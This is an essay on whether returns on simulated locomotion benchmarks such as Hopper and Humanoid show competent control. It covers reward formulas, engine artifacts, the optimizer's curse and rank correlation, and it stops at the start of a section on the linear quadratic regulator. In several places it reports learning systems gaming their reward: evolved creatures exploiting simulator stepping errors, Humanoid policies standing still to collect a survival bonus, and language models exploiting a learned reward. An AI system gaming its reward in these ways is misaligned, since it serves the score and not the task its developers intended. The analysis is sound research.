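# Do High Scores on Simulated Locomotion Benchmarks Show Competent Control?

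## The simulated tasks and how they are scored

Simulated locomotion benchmarks are standard tasks in which a computer program has to make a jointed body hop, run or walk inside a physics simulation. Researchers use them mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They train a controller on a task, often for millions of simulated time steps, and report how much reward it collects as its score. The best-known tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a free collection that OpenAI released in 2016, and its successor Gymnasium, which the nonprofit Farama Foundation maintains. Papers often treat a high score on these tasks as success at locomotion, but how far that is justified depends on how the reward is calculated.

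### The bodies and the policy

Five bodies recur throughout this literature. Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top, and Walker2d adds a second leg. HalfCheetah is a running animal with one front leg and one back leg. All three move in a vertical plane, so they cannot topple sideways. Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions. Ant has four legs and stands 75 cm tall but weighs only about 911 grams. Humanoid has a torso, two arms and two legs. The figures below come from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* reference pages and apply to version 5, the current one.

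| Body | Torques commanded | Numbers sensed | Seconds per step | Bonus per step for not falling | Points per step for each m/s of forward speed | Main condition that ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 11 | 0.008 | 1 | 1 | torso below 0.7 m, or tilted more than 0.2 radians |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 17 | 0.05 | none | 1 | never |
| Walker2d | 6 | 17 | 0.008 | 1 | 1 | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted more than 1 radian |
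| Ant | 8 | 105 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |
| Humanoid | 17 | 348 | 0.015 | 5 | 1.25 | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |

The controller in these tasks is a policy, a rule that takes in a list of numbers describing the body at every step and returns one torque, or turning force, for each driven joint. The policy is usually a neural network. Hopper's 11 numbers are the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. Humanoid's list is far longer, partly because it includes 130 numbers on the mass and inertia of the body parts and 78 on the external forces acting on them. A real robot would have to estimate most of these 208 numbers. The simulation engine supplies all the values directly, without sensor noise.

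A rollout is one run of a policy from the start to the end of an episode. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, which is 8 seconds of simulated time for Hopper, 15 for Humanoid and 50 for Ant. The task assigns a reward at each step, and the return is the sum of those rewards over the episode. A method's published score on Humanoid is almost always an average of returns.

That average covers a narrow range of conditions. According to Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview, these tasks randomize the initial state. The noise shifts each starting position and velocity by at most 0.005 for Hopper and 0.01 for Humanoid. The floor stays flat, and the masses and friction stay the same across rollouts.

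### How the physics engine moves a body

The bodies move inside MuJoCo (short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), which is a physics engine: software that computes how simulated bodies move and touch. Real motion is continuous, but an engine has to advance it in small jumps of length *h*. At each jump the engine works out the forces on the body and the resulting accelerations, and then updates everything. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the manual's chapter on numerical methods, gives the basic scheme in two lines:

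new velocity = old velocity + *h* × acceleration

new position = old position + *h* × new velocity

For Hopper, *h* is 0.002 seconds, and the engine makes four such jumps for each command from the policy. The scheme treats acceleration as constant within a jump, which is nearly right for slow movements but less so for fast ones, where the error can add energy that no force supplied. For instance, fast-spinning bodies can gain energy and fly out of control when an engine handles gyroscopic forces this crudely. MuJoCo now corrects for this in some cases. Smaller jumps reduce the error but slow the simulation, so task designers have to compromise between accuracy and speed.

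MuJoCo also approximates contact. When a foot meets the floor, MuJoCo lets it sink in slightly and computes a force that pushes the two apart. As a side effect, a foot can start to slip only if it also moves slightly away from the floor. MuJoCo's developers concede that this is undesirable but say the effect is numerically small. They also argue that the usual alternative, perfectly hard contact, is an approximation too, since all real materials deform and robot builders usually make the contacting parts soft. This seems a fair defense of the engine as a general tool, but it leaves open what happens when a learning algorithm searches for higher reward over millions of steps.

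An engine artifact is simulated behavior that comes from the engine's approximations and has no physical counterpart. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed simulated creatures by artificial selection, describes a simulator whose basic method of stepping through time worked well at ordinary speeds. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so fast that the stepping errors accumulated and propelled them. After the researchers patched the simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

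Mistakes in a model are a separate problem. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, according to the Farama Foundation's change log. A real walker could wear mismatched soles, so a policy that adapted to them would be solving a physically possible task, but not the one the designers intended.

Both kinds of defect are still easy to produce. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes an auditing program that tried to break newly generated robot simulations using only permitted robot actions. The program found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In one, a ball pushed into simulated turf shot away at high speed with no robot touching it. AI agents had just written these simulations and repaired the defects in the next round, so the figure probably overstates how common defects are in benchmarks that researchers have used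 for a decade.

### From model-based control to standard benchmark

Yuval Tassa, Tom Erez and Emanuel Todorov introduced the original Hopper and Humanoid as test problems for model predictive control. This type of controller uses a model of the body to simulate a short stretch of the future, carries out the first step of the best plan it finds, and then plans again from the body's new state. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, recalls this origin and judges that the planner's gaits looked considerably better than those that popular reinforcement learning methods typically produce. More recently, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025), including Erez and Tassa, ran a simple version of the approach on real four-legged and humanoid robots in *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*.

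Among the other bodies, Walker2d extends Hopper, HalfCheetah is based on Paweł Wawrzyński's work on a cat-like robot that learns to run, and Ant comes from a reinforcement learning paper by John Schulman and colleagues.

The move to reinforcement learning changed what the tasks demand. A planner already has a model of the body's mechanics and needs the reward only to choose among movements it can predict. The reinforcement learning methods that Gym users usually compare start without a model, so they must learn from rollouts both how the body works and what the designers want it to do. The reward formula is their only description of the task, so they have no information about any requirement the designers left out.

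OpenAI Gym made the tasks easy to install and run, and they spread quickly. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) called Gym's set "the de-facto benchmark" for continuous control. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used the set. It also says that the body models, which date from around 2012, "are not realistic relative to actual robot systems", and that standard training algorithms can now solve even the hardest tasks.

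DeepMind's alternative, the Control Suite, uses the same engine and much the same bodies. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1 at every step, so a 1,000-step episode yields a score between 0 and 1,000. Episodes do not end when the body falls. The cheetah's running reward stops rising at 10 m/s, whereas the reward for Gym's HalfCheetah has no cap on speed. Tassa and colleagues cite a warning from Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s, that any bug that leaks energy will "inevitably be discovered and exploited". They therefore ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the designs until they judged the physics stable and free of exploits, though this check could reveal only the exploits those algorithms found. The suite also deliberately leaves the style of movement open, so its Humanoid may run backwards or sideways.

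### What a Humanoid score counts

Gym's Humanoid shows most clearly how a return can mislead. Its reward at each step is

5 + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of squared torques) − a small penalty for contact forces.

The 5 is a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every time step in which the body has not fallen. As Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, a Humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it topples forward at the end, it earns slightly more than 5,000.

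The formula can also be used to convert a score into a distance. Since a step lasts 0.015 seconds, each metre of forward travel adds 1.25 ÷ 0.015, or about 83 points. Researchers had been comparing methods by how many episodes each needed to reach a threshold score. One published threshold was 5,280. Ignoring the penalties, a policy that stays up for the whole 15-second episode can reach it by travelling about 3.4 metres, a slow pace of about 0.2 m/s. Another published threshold was 2,500, which a body can reach by standing still for half an episode. Mania and colleagues did not consider either threshold meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000, which works out to 12 metres over a full episode, or 0.8 m/s.

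By the same arithmetic, a score of 11,500, near the top of what researchers had reported by 2018, can't come from standing still. It implies that the body travelled at least 78 metres in 15 seconds, or 5.2 m/s. The bonus undermines scores around 5,000, but very high scores are still good evidence of speed, if not of how the body achieves it.

The bonus also affects training. A policy that runs well but falls after 200 steps would have to average 16 m/s before the fall to match the 5,000 points for standing still. Early attempts at walking nearly always end in falls, so the bonus strongly favors standing still during learning. Mania and colleagues found that their own method settled on policies that stood motionless for a thousand steps, and they had to subtract the bonus during training to get movement. They guess that the designers included it to help policies that add random variation to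 their commands, which keeps the body moving anyway.

The bonus is a smaller problem for other bodies. Hopper earns 1,000 points for standing still, while Gymnasium lists 3,800 as its reward threshold. HalfCheetah has no bonus, so its return divided by 1,000 is its average speed minus a penalty for effort. The size of that penalty varies widely between tasks. Full torque on every joint takes 4 points per step from Ant's score, as much as Ant would gain from moving at 4 m/s, but only about 0.27 from Humanoid's. It takes 0.003 from Hopper's, so a Hopper policy can drive its motors wildly with almost no effect on its score.

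Scores from different versions are not strictly comparable either. Before version 5, the tasks gave the survival bonus even on steps when the body had already fallen, and in version 4 of Humanoid a bug set the contact penalty to zero. The condition for the bonus is also specific to one body's proportions. *PhySA* (2026), a project on smoother humanoid movement, carried over a 1.1-metre height threshold from its Humanoid setup to a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. The threshold applies to the height of the trunk above the floor, which is only 0.793 metres on an upright G1, so the robot could not meet the condition even when standing. The error accounted for part of a failed replication.

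### What a high return is evidence of

Some researchers take a high return as evidence of skilled control, and there is a reasonable case for this. Legged bodies are unstable, and their equations of motion change whenever a foot lands or lifts. A policy that drives Humanoid at running speed for a full episode has to coordinate 17 joints at each of a thousand consecutive steps. The training method found that policy without a model of the body's mechanics. The Farama Foundation still describes the tasks as a "cornerstone" in developing reinforcement learning methods.

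A more modest claim is that the return is evidence about the optimizer, the training algorithm that searched for the policy. Every method is tested with the same reward and physics engine, so one that reaches a given return in fewer rollouts has searched better, whatever the movement looks like. Most papers use the benchmarks this way. But the comparison is informative only if the tasks are hard, and by 2018 a simple random search over linear policies had matched the leading methods. Recht concluded that the tasks were considerably easier than people had believed.

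Recht goes further and suggests that the benchmarks are "more about taking advantage of simulation approximations in MuJoCo" than about learning to walk sensibly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides precedents for this worry. It collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by learning systems, most of them firsthand, and describes models trained by reinforcement learning as "exceptionally prone" to breaking the constraints their developers meant to impose. However, a collection of cases cannot show how often this happens on Hopper or Humanoid. Recht's own evidence is that very simple policies suffice and that the gaits look peculiar. Neither fact demonstrates an artifact of the physics engine, and a peculiar gait may still obey the laws of physics.

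Some of the policies that Mania and colleagues trained made Humanoid hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. The forward reward depends only on how far the center of mass travels, so none of these gaits directly lowers it. Someone comparing training algorithms might well count such a policy as a success, but an engineer who needs a walking robot probably would not. It is impossible to tell from the return whether any of these gaits relied on an engine artifact.

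## What a score must predict to count as evidence of competence

People draw at least four different conclusions from a high return:

- The policy does the task as its designers intended, in the simulator where it trained.
- The policy copes with changed conditions, such as a push or a heavier torso.
- The policy works in another physics engine or on a real robot.
- The algorithm that produced the policy is a good learning algorithm.

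Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false. For example, Mania and colleagues' random search was good at finding reward, but some of the Humanoids it trained hopped on one leg.

A policy can also do its task properly and still be fragile. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained policies on the Gym tasks and checked by eye that they were proficient. Their walker walked very well when it started upright and close to its normal stride, but after a small disturbance it fell over and could not get up. They attribute this to the task design. Every episode starts from nearly the same pose and stops soon after a fall, so the policy experiences only the states it passes through while walking normally.

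Success in one engine does not guarantee success in another either. *PolySim* (2025) describes controllers for the Unitree G1 humanoid that were trained in several simulators at once. In MuJoCo, their rate of successful execution was 52.8% better than that of a baseline trained only in Isaac Sim. This suggests that the baseline had learned something specific to Isaac Sim, though more varied training may help for other reasons. The claim about hardware is hard to test directly for Gym's Ant, because the simulated body is so light for its size that it would be difficult to build. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a physical version that is a third of the simulated Ant's size but heavier.

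The quality of the algorithm is a separate question. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, point out that researchers use benchmarks to test methods for obtaining policies, and may not care about the policies themselves. An algorithm could be excellent even if every policy it trained in MuJoCo fell over on a real floor, because an engineer could run it again in a better simulator or on the robot itself. But a high return on one task is weak evidence for an algorithm too. Voelcker and colleagues expect a good algorithm to do well across tasks with similar objectives, and found that the ranking of algorithms changed between two versions of Hopper. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, add that a rigorous comparison often needs more computing time than researchers have.

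### Benchmark validity and control competence

Psychologists face a similar problem with intelligence tests, where a score on puzzles has to support a conclusion about general ability or about which candidate to hire. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies their solution to machine learning. On this account, validity is the degree to which a score supports a stated inference, rather than a property of the test. A score supports a conclusion only with further assumptions, and more ambitious conclusions need more of them. Whether Humanoid is a valid benchmark therefore depends on what someone infers from its scores. The practical check is whether a score predicts the outcome that the inference is about. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) similarly defines construct validity as how well an experimental setting relates to the research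 claim.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, test cases should be independent of the model if a score is to estimate performance on new cases. This is why people who train image classifiers keep the test images out of the training set. The Gym tasks have no such separation. Apart from small random shifts at the start, a policy's return measures how well it performs in the conditions it was trained in.

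A benchmark's rankings can be valid even when its scores are not. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is stronger evidence of which model is better than of a model's error rate. Given the Hopper results, we shouldn't assume that rankings on locomotion benchmarks are also valid.

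In most of these inferences, the score is meant to predict control competence, which is the ability to produce the intended movement reliably over a stated range of conditions, including some that were absent from training. Three awkward cases help show what this definition implies.

Suppose a Humanoid runs at 5 m/s with its arms flailing, and keeps running when the floor is more slippery or its torso is heavier. The policy is competent if its designers wanted fast forward travel without falls, but not if they wanted a humanlike run. In the first case, the flailing is a matter of gait quality, which covers measured properties such as energy use and smoothness. Researchers applying this definition have to say which movement they intended, because the reward formula often doesn't specify it.

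A robust policy may also earn a modest return. Rajeswaran and colleagues modified the walker task so that some episodes began with the body lying on the ground. A linear policy learned to get up and move forward, though its gait was less efficient than those of more complex policies. It would rank low on a leaderboard, but over any range of conditions that includes falls, it is more competent than a faster walker that cannot get up.

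The hardest case is a policy that withstands pushes, slopes and heavier limbs in MuJoCo but collapses in every other physics engine. By the definition, it is competent over a range of conditions within MuJoCo but not over any range that includes other engines. That might satisfy an animator whose character will never leave MuJoCo, but it would not satisfy a robot builder. One could object that the definition is too generous because it counts a gait that depends on an engine artifact as competent somewhere, but that claim is so narrow that it should mislead nobody about robots. A more serious problem is that almost any policy is competent over the conditions in which it happened to succeed, so the definition is useful only if researchers state the range before they see the results.

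### Why the best simulated score is too high

Even a simulator that favors no policy on average will tend to overrate the policy that scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this holds for decisions in general. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, work out the equivalent for robot policies.

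Let θ be the adjustable numbers that define a policy, and let J(θ) be the policy's true value, which is its average return over all the versions of the physics it might face. Nobody can compute J exactly, so training uses a sample of *n* simulators with different masses, friction, delays and so on, and looks for the policy with the highest average return across them, Ĵ(θ). For any policy chosen before the simulators are sampled, Ĵ is correct on average, because overestimates from some samples balance underestimates from others.

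Now let θ* be the policy with the highest true value. It is one of the candidates in every sample, so the highest estimate can never be lower than the estimate for θ*:

max Ĵ(θ) ≥ Ĵ(θ*)

Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns the right-hand side into J(θ*), which is the highest true value that any policy can reach. Therefore:

average of max Ĵ(θ) ≥ max J(θ)

The left side minus the right side is the simulation optimization bias. It is zero only if θ* scores highest, or ties for highest, in every sample. Otherwise the winning policy wins partly because it suits the particular simulators in the sample, and its score overstates what any policy can achieve. Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected bias cannot grow as *n* increases. Intuitively, it is harder for a policy to suit the quirks of many simulators at once. Ordinary Gym training uses a single simulator with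 fixed settings.

The bias describes how misleading the score is. A separate quantity, the optimality gap, describes how much performance the researcher loses by choosing the wrong policy. For a chosen policy θᶜ it is

J(θ*) − J(θᶜ)

that is, the best achievable true value minus the true value of the policy in hand. If training really does find the policy with the highest estimate, the expected difference between its score and its true value is the bias plus the expected optimality gap.

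Muratore and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop training. Their method trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then trains several reference policies, each on a fresh set, and measures how far the candidate falls behind each reference policy on that policy's set. It uses these differences to calculate an upper limit on the optimality gap at a chosen level of confidence. If the limit is too high, the method starts again with more simulators.

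The resulting policies ran on two real devices, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its center and a cart that balances a pole. Each policy had 40 trials on the first device and 10 on the second. Policies trained with a standard algorithm on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. Policies trained on varied simulators succeeded in most cases. This is clear evidence that a policy can solve a simulated task and fail the real one. It is weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because the successful policies include some from an older method that varied the simulators without using the rule. Neither device has legs or makes and breaks contact with the ground, so the results may not carry over to walking.

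The theory also assumes, as Muratore and colleagues acknowledge, that the target comes from the same distribution as the training simulators. Nobody can guarantee this for a real robot. If every simulator in the sample handles contact in the same unrealistic way, varying the masses will not expose a policy that exploits it. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulations often underestimate friction, and averaging over simulators that share this error does not remove it. The approach is attractive because it needs no robot trials, whereas measuring the correlation between simulated and real scores does.

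### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains 100 policies whose true skill has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The simulator adds an error to each policy's score, independent of skill, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Each error comes from how that policy interacts with this particular simulator, so running more rollouts in it does not reduce the error.

The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score will therefore be about 100 + 2.5 × 14.1, or 135.

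To work out how good this policy really is, we need to know how much of its 35-point lead comes from skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which deals with language models that exploit errors in a learned reward, gives the formula:

expected skill = mean skill + (score − mean score) × skill variance ÷ (skill variance + error variance)

Here the last factor is 100 ÷ 200, so only half the lead is real and the policy is worth about 118.

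The same example illustrates both of Muratore and colleagues' quantities. The most skilled of the 100 policies has a true score of about 125 on average. The top observed score is about 10.4 points higher, which is the simulation optimization bias. The true score of the policy the researcher picks is about 7.3 points lower, which is the optimality gap. The two add up to the full overstatement of nearly 18 points.

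Searching through more policies increases the overstatement. With 10,000 policies, the top score would be about 154, and the policy that earned it would have a true skill of about 127. The researcher gets a better policy than before, but the score overstates its skill by about 27 points.

### Rankings, and what happens among the best policies

An inflated score would matter less if simulation still ranked policies in the right order. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) treats accurate scores and accurate rankings as separate requirements. It defines the sim-to-real gap as a policy's simulated score minus its real one, and adds that methods that rank highly in simulation should also rank highly on hardware.

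Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (the same order). The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference *d* between each policy's two ranks and calculates

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

where *n* is the number of policies. Consider five invented policies:

| Policy | Simulated return | Rank in simulation | Meters walked on a robot | Rank on the robot |
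|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,200 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5,100 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 5,000 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| D | 3,200 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 1,500 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Only A and C change places, each by two ranks, so the sum of *d*² is 8 and the rank correlation is 1 − 48 ÷ 120 = 0.6. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is 0.97 because D and E are far behind in both columns. But among the three best policies, the rank correlation is −1, and the policy that scored highest in simulation is the worst of the three.

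How much this matters depends on how much performance a wrong choice loses. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore reports the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric takes the largest real-world difference in performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. For the table, the result is 1 meter. Published rank correlations can be low. For nine robot manipulation models, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports values between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the measure of success.

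A low correlation does not necessarily mean that the simulator is poor, because the result also depends on which policies the researcher compares. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the ordinary correlation between a true goal and a measure with independent error as

1 ÷ √(1 + error variance ÷ goal variance)

In the example of the 100 policies, the two variances are equal, so the correlation between score and skill is 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71. Suppose the researcher looks only at policies that have finished learning, and their skill has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10. The simulator's errors are as large as before, but the correlation falls to 1 ÷ √26, or about 0.20.

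If we pick two policies at random from the full set, the one with the higher score is more skilled 75% of the time. Among the converged policies, this falls to 56%, not much better than chance. A 10-point lead in score indicates 5 points of extra skill in the full set, but only about 0.4 points among the converged policies. To get back to a correlation of 0.71, a researcher would have to average the scores from 25 simulators with independent errors, and real engines probably share too many assumptions for their errors to be independent.

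A high correlation between simulated and real performance does not show that a simulator can distinguish between the best policies if the set tested also includes half-trained ones. When the policies are all of similar quality, a low correlation may reflect that narrow range more than any unusual defect in the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real-world success rates. Leading methods on the Gym tasks may well be this similar, since standard algorithms can now solve all of those tasks.

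### If the errors are not normal

Assuming independent, normally distributed errors is a simplification, and in some ways an optimistic one. With such errors, stricter selection still raises average skill. If the researcher kept the top 1% by score from a very large number of policies like those in the first example, the correlation between score and skill within that group would be only about 0.30, but its average skill would be about 119. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because the true goal keeps improving even as the measure becomes less informative among the top scorers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that the expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises, if the errors are independent, extreme errors are rare enough, and the true value has no upper limit.

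Errors from exploiting a physics engine may have a heavy tail, because most policies gain nothing from a bug but a few may gain a great deal, like the simulated creatures that propelled themselves by twitching. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme skill, the correlation between score and skill can become negative among the top scorers, so that choosing a higher score tends to mean choosing a worse policy. Even a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal may then be unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the worst candidates have the largest errors, so the expected true value falls toward its minimum as the score rises.

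It is unclear which case describes simulated locomotion. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that researchers still need to measure how common heavy tails are in real applications. Reward design probably matters too. DeepMind's Control Suite caps its scores, which limits how much a policy can gain from a bug, whereas Gym's HalfCheetah has an uncapped speed reward.

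## Experiments with linear and open-loop policies

By early 2017, researchers widely assumed that simulated running needed deep neural networks, because these had produced the best-known results. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this by training much simpler policies on the same Gym tasks. Two later groups went further, one by replacing the learning algorithm with random search and the other by removing nearly all of the policy's information about the body.

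### Linear and radial-basis policies

A linear policy computes each torque as a weighted sum of the sensed numbers plus a constant. During training it also adds random noise, so that it tries slightly different actions:

torques = W × sensed numbers + b + noise

Hopper senses 11 numbers and drives three joints, so its weight matrix W has only 33 entries. Rajeswaran and colleagues also tried what they call an RBF policy, after the radial basis functions that it approximates. This policy first turns the sensed numbers into a longer list of features:

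feature *i* = sin((sum over *j* of P*ᵢⱼ* × sensed number *j*) ÷ ν + φ*ᵢ*)

The researchers draw the numbers P and φ at random once and then keep them fixed, while ν sets how sharply the features respond to changes in the body. Training adjusts only the constant, the noise level, and the weights that combine the features into torques, so the policy is a two-layer neural network with an untrained first layer.

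They trained both kinds of policy with a natural policy gradient. This method runs the noisy policy for several rollouts and estimates which actions led to more reward than usual. It then calculates a gradient *g*, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ so that those actions become more likely. Equal changes to two parameters can alter a policy's behavior by very different amounts, so the method corrects *g* with a matrix F that measures this sensitivity:

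new θ = θ + √(δ ÷ *g*ᵀF⁻¹*g*) × F⁻¹*g*

The square root makes every step change the behavior by the same amount. Setting δ = 0.05 worked for all the tasks.

The table gives the final scores with the noise switched off. Swimmer is a chain of three links that swims in a plane. The network scores are those listed on OpenAI Gym's website in February 2017 for policies trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a leading algorithm at the time.

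| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The RBF policy beat the network on five of the six tasks. The linear policy beat the network only on Swimmer, but was never more than 14% behind. These margins are fragile. With the noise left on, the RBF policy leads on only three tasks, and the learning curves average only three training runs. It seems safest to conclude that the simple policies did about as well as the networks. The simple policies also had far fewer parameters, and Rajeswaran and colleagues report that linear policies trained almost 20 times faster.

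The simple policies were also brittle. The walker fell after a small disturbance, and a swimmer could not turn back once its heading had changed. To test whether the training conditions were the cause, the researchers redesigned four of the tasks. Some episodes began with the walker lying on the ground, or with the swimmer or ant facing the wrong way. Episodes no longer ended after a fall, and the reward for the walker and hopper penalized having the torso at the wrong height.

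They then pushed the walker and the hopper along their direction of travel for half a second and measured how far each got. None of the policies had been pushed in training. They compared policies trained with the usual early endings, without them but from nearly identical starts, and from varied starts. Varied starts were important for the best results, and the RBF policies were more robust. On the redesigned walker task, an RBF policy with 500 features scored highest, ahead of a fully connected network.

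This suggests that the brittleness came mainly from the narrow range of situations in training. The same simple type of policy could be fragile or fairly robust, depending on where its episodes began.

### Augmented random search

Mania and colleagues kept the linear policy and simplified the learning algorithm. Their method, augmented random search (ARS), makes no attempt to work out which actions were good. It changes the policy's weights at random and checks whether the total return goes up:

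1. Start with a weight matrix M full of zeros.
2. Draw N random matrices δ₁ to δ*ₙ* of the same shape as M.
3. For each δ*ₖ*, run one rollout with the weights M + νδ*ₖ* and another with M − νδ*ₖ*, where ν is a small number.
4. Rank the random matrices by the better of their two returns and keep the top *b*.
5. Update the weights with the formula below, then return to step 2.

new M = M + (α ÷ (*b* × σ)) × sum over the top *b* of [return(M + νδ*ₖ*) − return(M − νδ*ₖ*)] × δ*ₖ*

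If adding δ*ₖ* gave a higher return than subtracting it, M moves toward δ*ₖ*; otherwise it moves away. The number α sets the step size, and σ is the standard deviation of the 2*b* returns in the update.

The basic version of this search is at least 50 years old, and dividing each step by σ is one of three additions to it. As Humanoid learns to run, small changes to the policy's weights more often make it fall early, so the returns within a single update vary more. Without the division, steps at the 300th update would be about a thousand times larger than at the start.

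The next addition in ARS normalizes each sensed number by subtracting its average over all the states encountered so far and dividing by its standard deviation. If one number ranges from 90 to 100 and another from −1 to 1, a random change to the first number's weight would otherwise affect the torques far more than an equal change to the second's. Mania and colleagues could not train a linear Humanoid policy without normalization.

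The last addition is to keep only the top *b* directions. To reach a threshold score of 4,390 on Walker2d, the method needed 24,000 episodes with this addition and 89,600 without it. The researchers left the survival bonus out of training but kept it in the reported scores.

Their best linear policy for Humanoid averaged 11,600, higher than any result they had found in the literature. The next table compares ARS on four other tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that trains neural networks and encourages varied actions. Mania and colleagues read the SAC scores off published graphs. The last column gives the highest average return ARS achieved across all the settings they tried.

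| Task | Training steps | ARS | SAC | Best ARS result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 | 3,909 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 | 5,146 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 | 6,722 |

HalfCheetah is the clear exception. Its scores correspond to average speeds of roughly 5 m/s for the linear policy and 11.5 m/s for the network. Mania and colleagues call linear policies "perfectly adequate" for the MuJoCo tasks, which seems too strong here. It is unclear whether no linear policy can run that fast or random search failed to find one. The network's extra speed could come from better coordination or from more exploitation of the physics engine, and the return does not show which.

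On a machine with 48 processors, ARS took a median of 21 minutes to reach a score of 6,000 on Humanoid. OpenAI's evolution strategies, a more elaborate form of random search, had needed about 15 times as much total processor time. Because ARS needed so little computation, Mania and colleagues could train policies with 100 different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices of a training run. About 70% of the seeds produced successful policies on every task except Walker2d, where only about 20% did. Some of the failed runs were just slow, while others got stuck in odd gaits.

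### Do the policies exploit MuJoCo?

Recht, a co-author of the ARS paper, based his criticisms of the benchmarks on this work. He claimed that the tasks are easy, and made the much stronger claim that they mainly reward the use of MuJoCo's approximations.

The results support the claim that the tasks are easy, since a good policy can be very simple, but a simple policy may still be hard to find. On Walker2d, the best linear policy scored far above earlier published results, yet four out of five seeds failed.

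Evidence for the stronger claim would have to show that the return depends on the physics engine's approximations. A researcher could shorten the time step, change how the engine computes contact, or run the same policy in another engine, and see whether the score drops sharply. Mania and colleagues ran none of these tests, and they mention exploitation only as a possibility, when warning against comparisons that rely on simulation alone. The simplicity of the policies is also inconclusive. If 33 weights can make Hopper hop, there may be little need for unphysical tricks, but a trick can also be simple enough for such a small policy to produce.

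Some of the speeds do look suspicious. After subtracting the survival bonus, a Walker2d score of 11,389 implies an average speed of at least 10.4 m/s, about the same as Usain Bolt's average in his 9.58-second 100 metres. But very strong motors could also explain this. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that most of the tasks are easy when the body has enough power, and that weaker motors or heavier bodies produced movement that looked more realistic. Excessive motor strength is a flaw in the model of the body, so another physics engine running the same model would reproduce it. Recht's stronger claim may still be true, but these experiments support only the weaker one.

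### The linear quadratic regulator as a benchmark

Both Recht and the ARS paper propose a different test problem, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It is a standard problem in control theory, in which the state *x* of a system changes according to a fixed linear rule:

next *x* = A*x* + B*u* + noise

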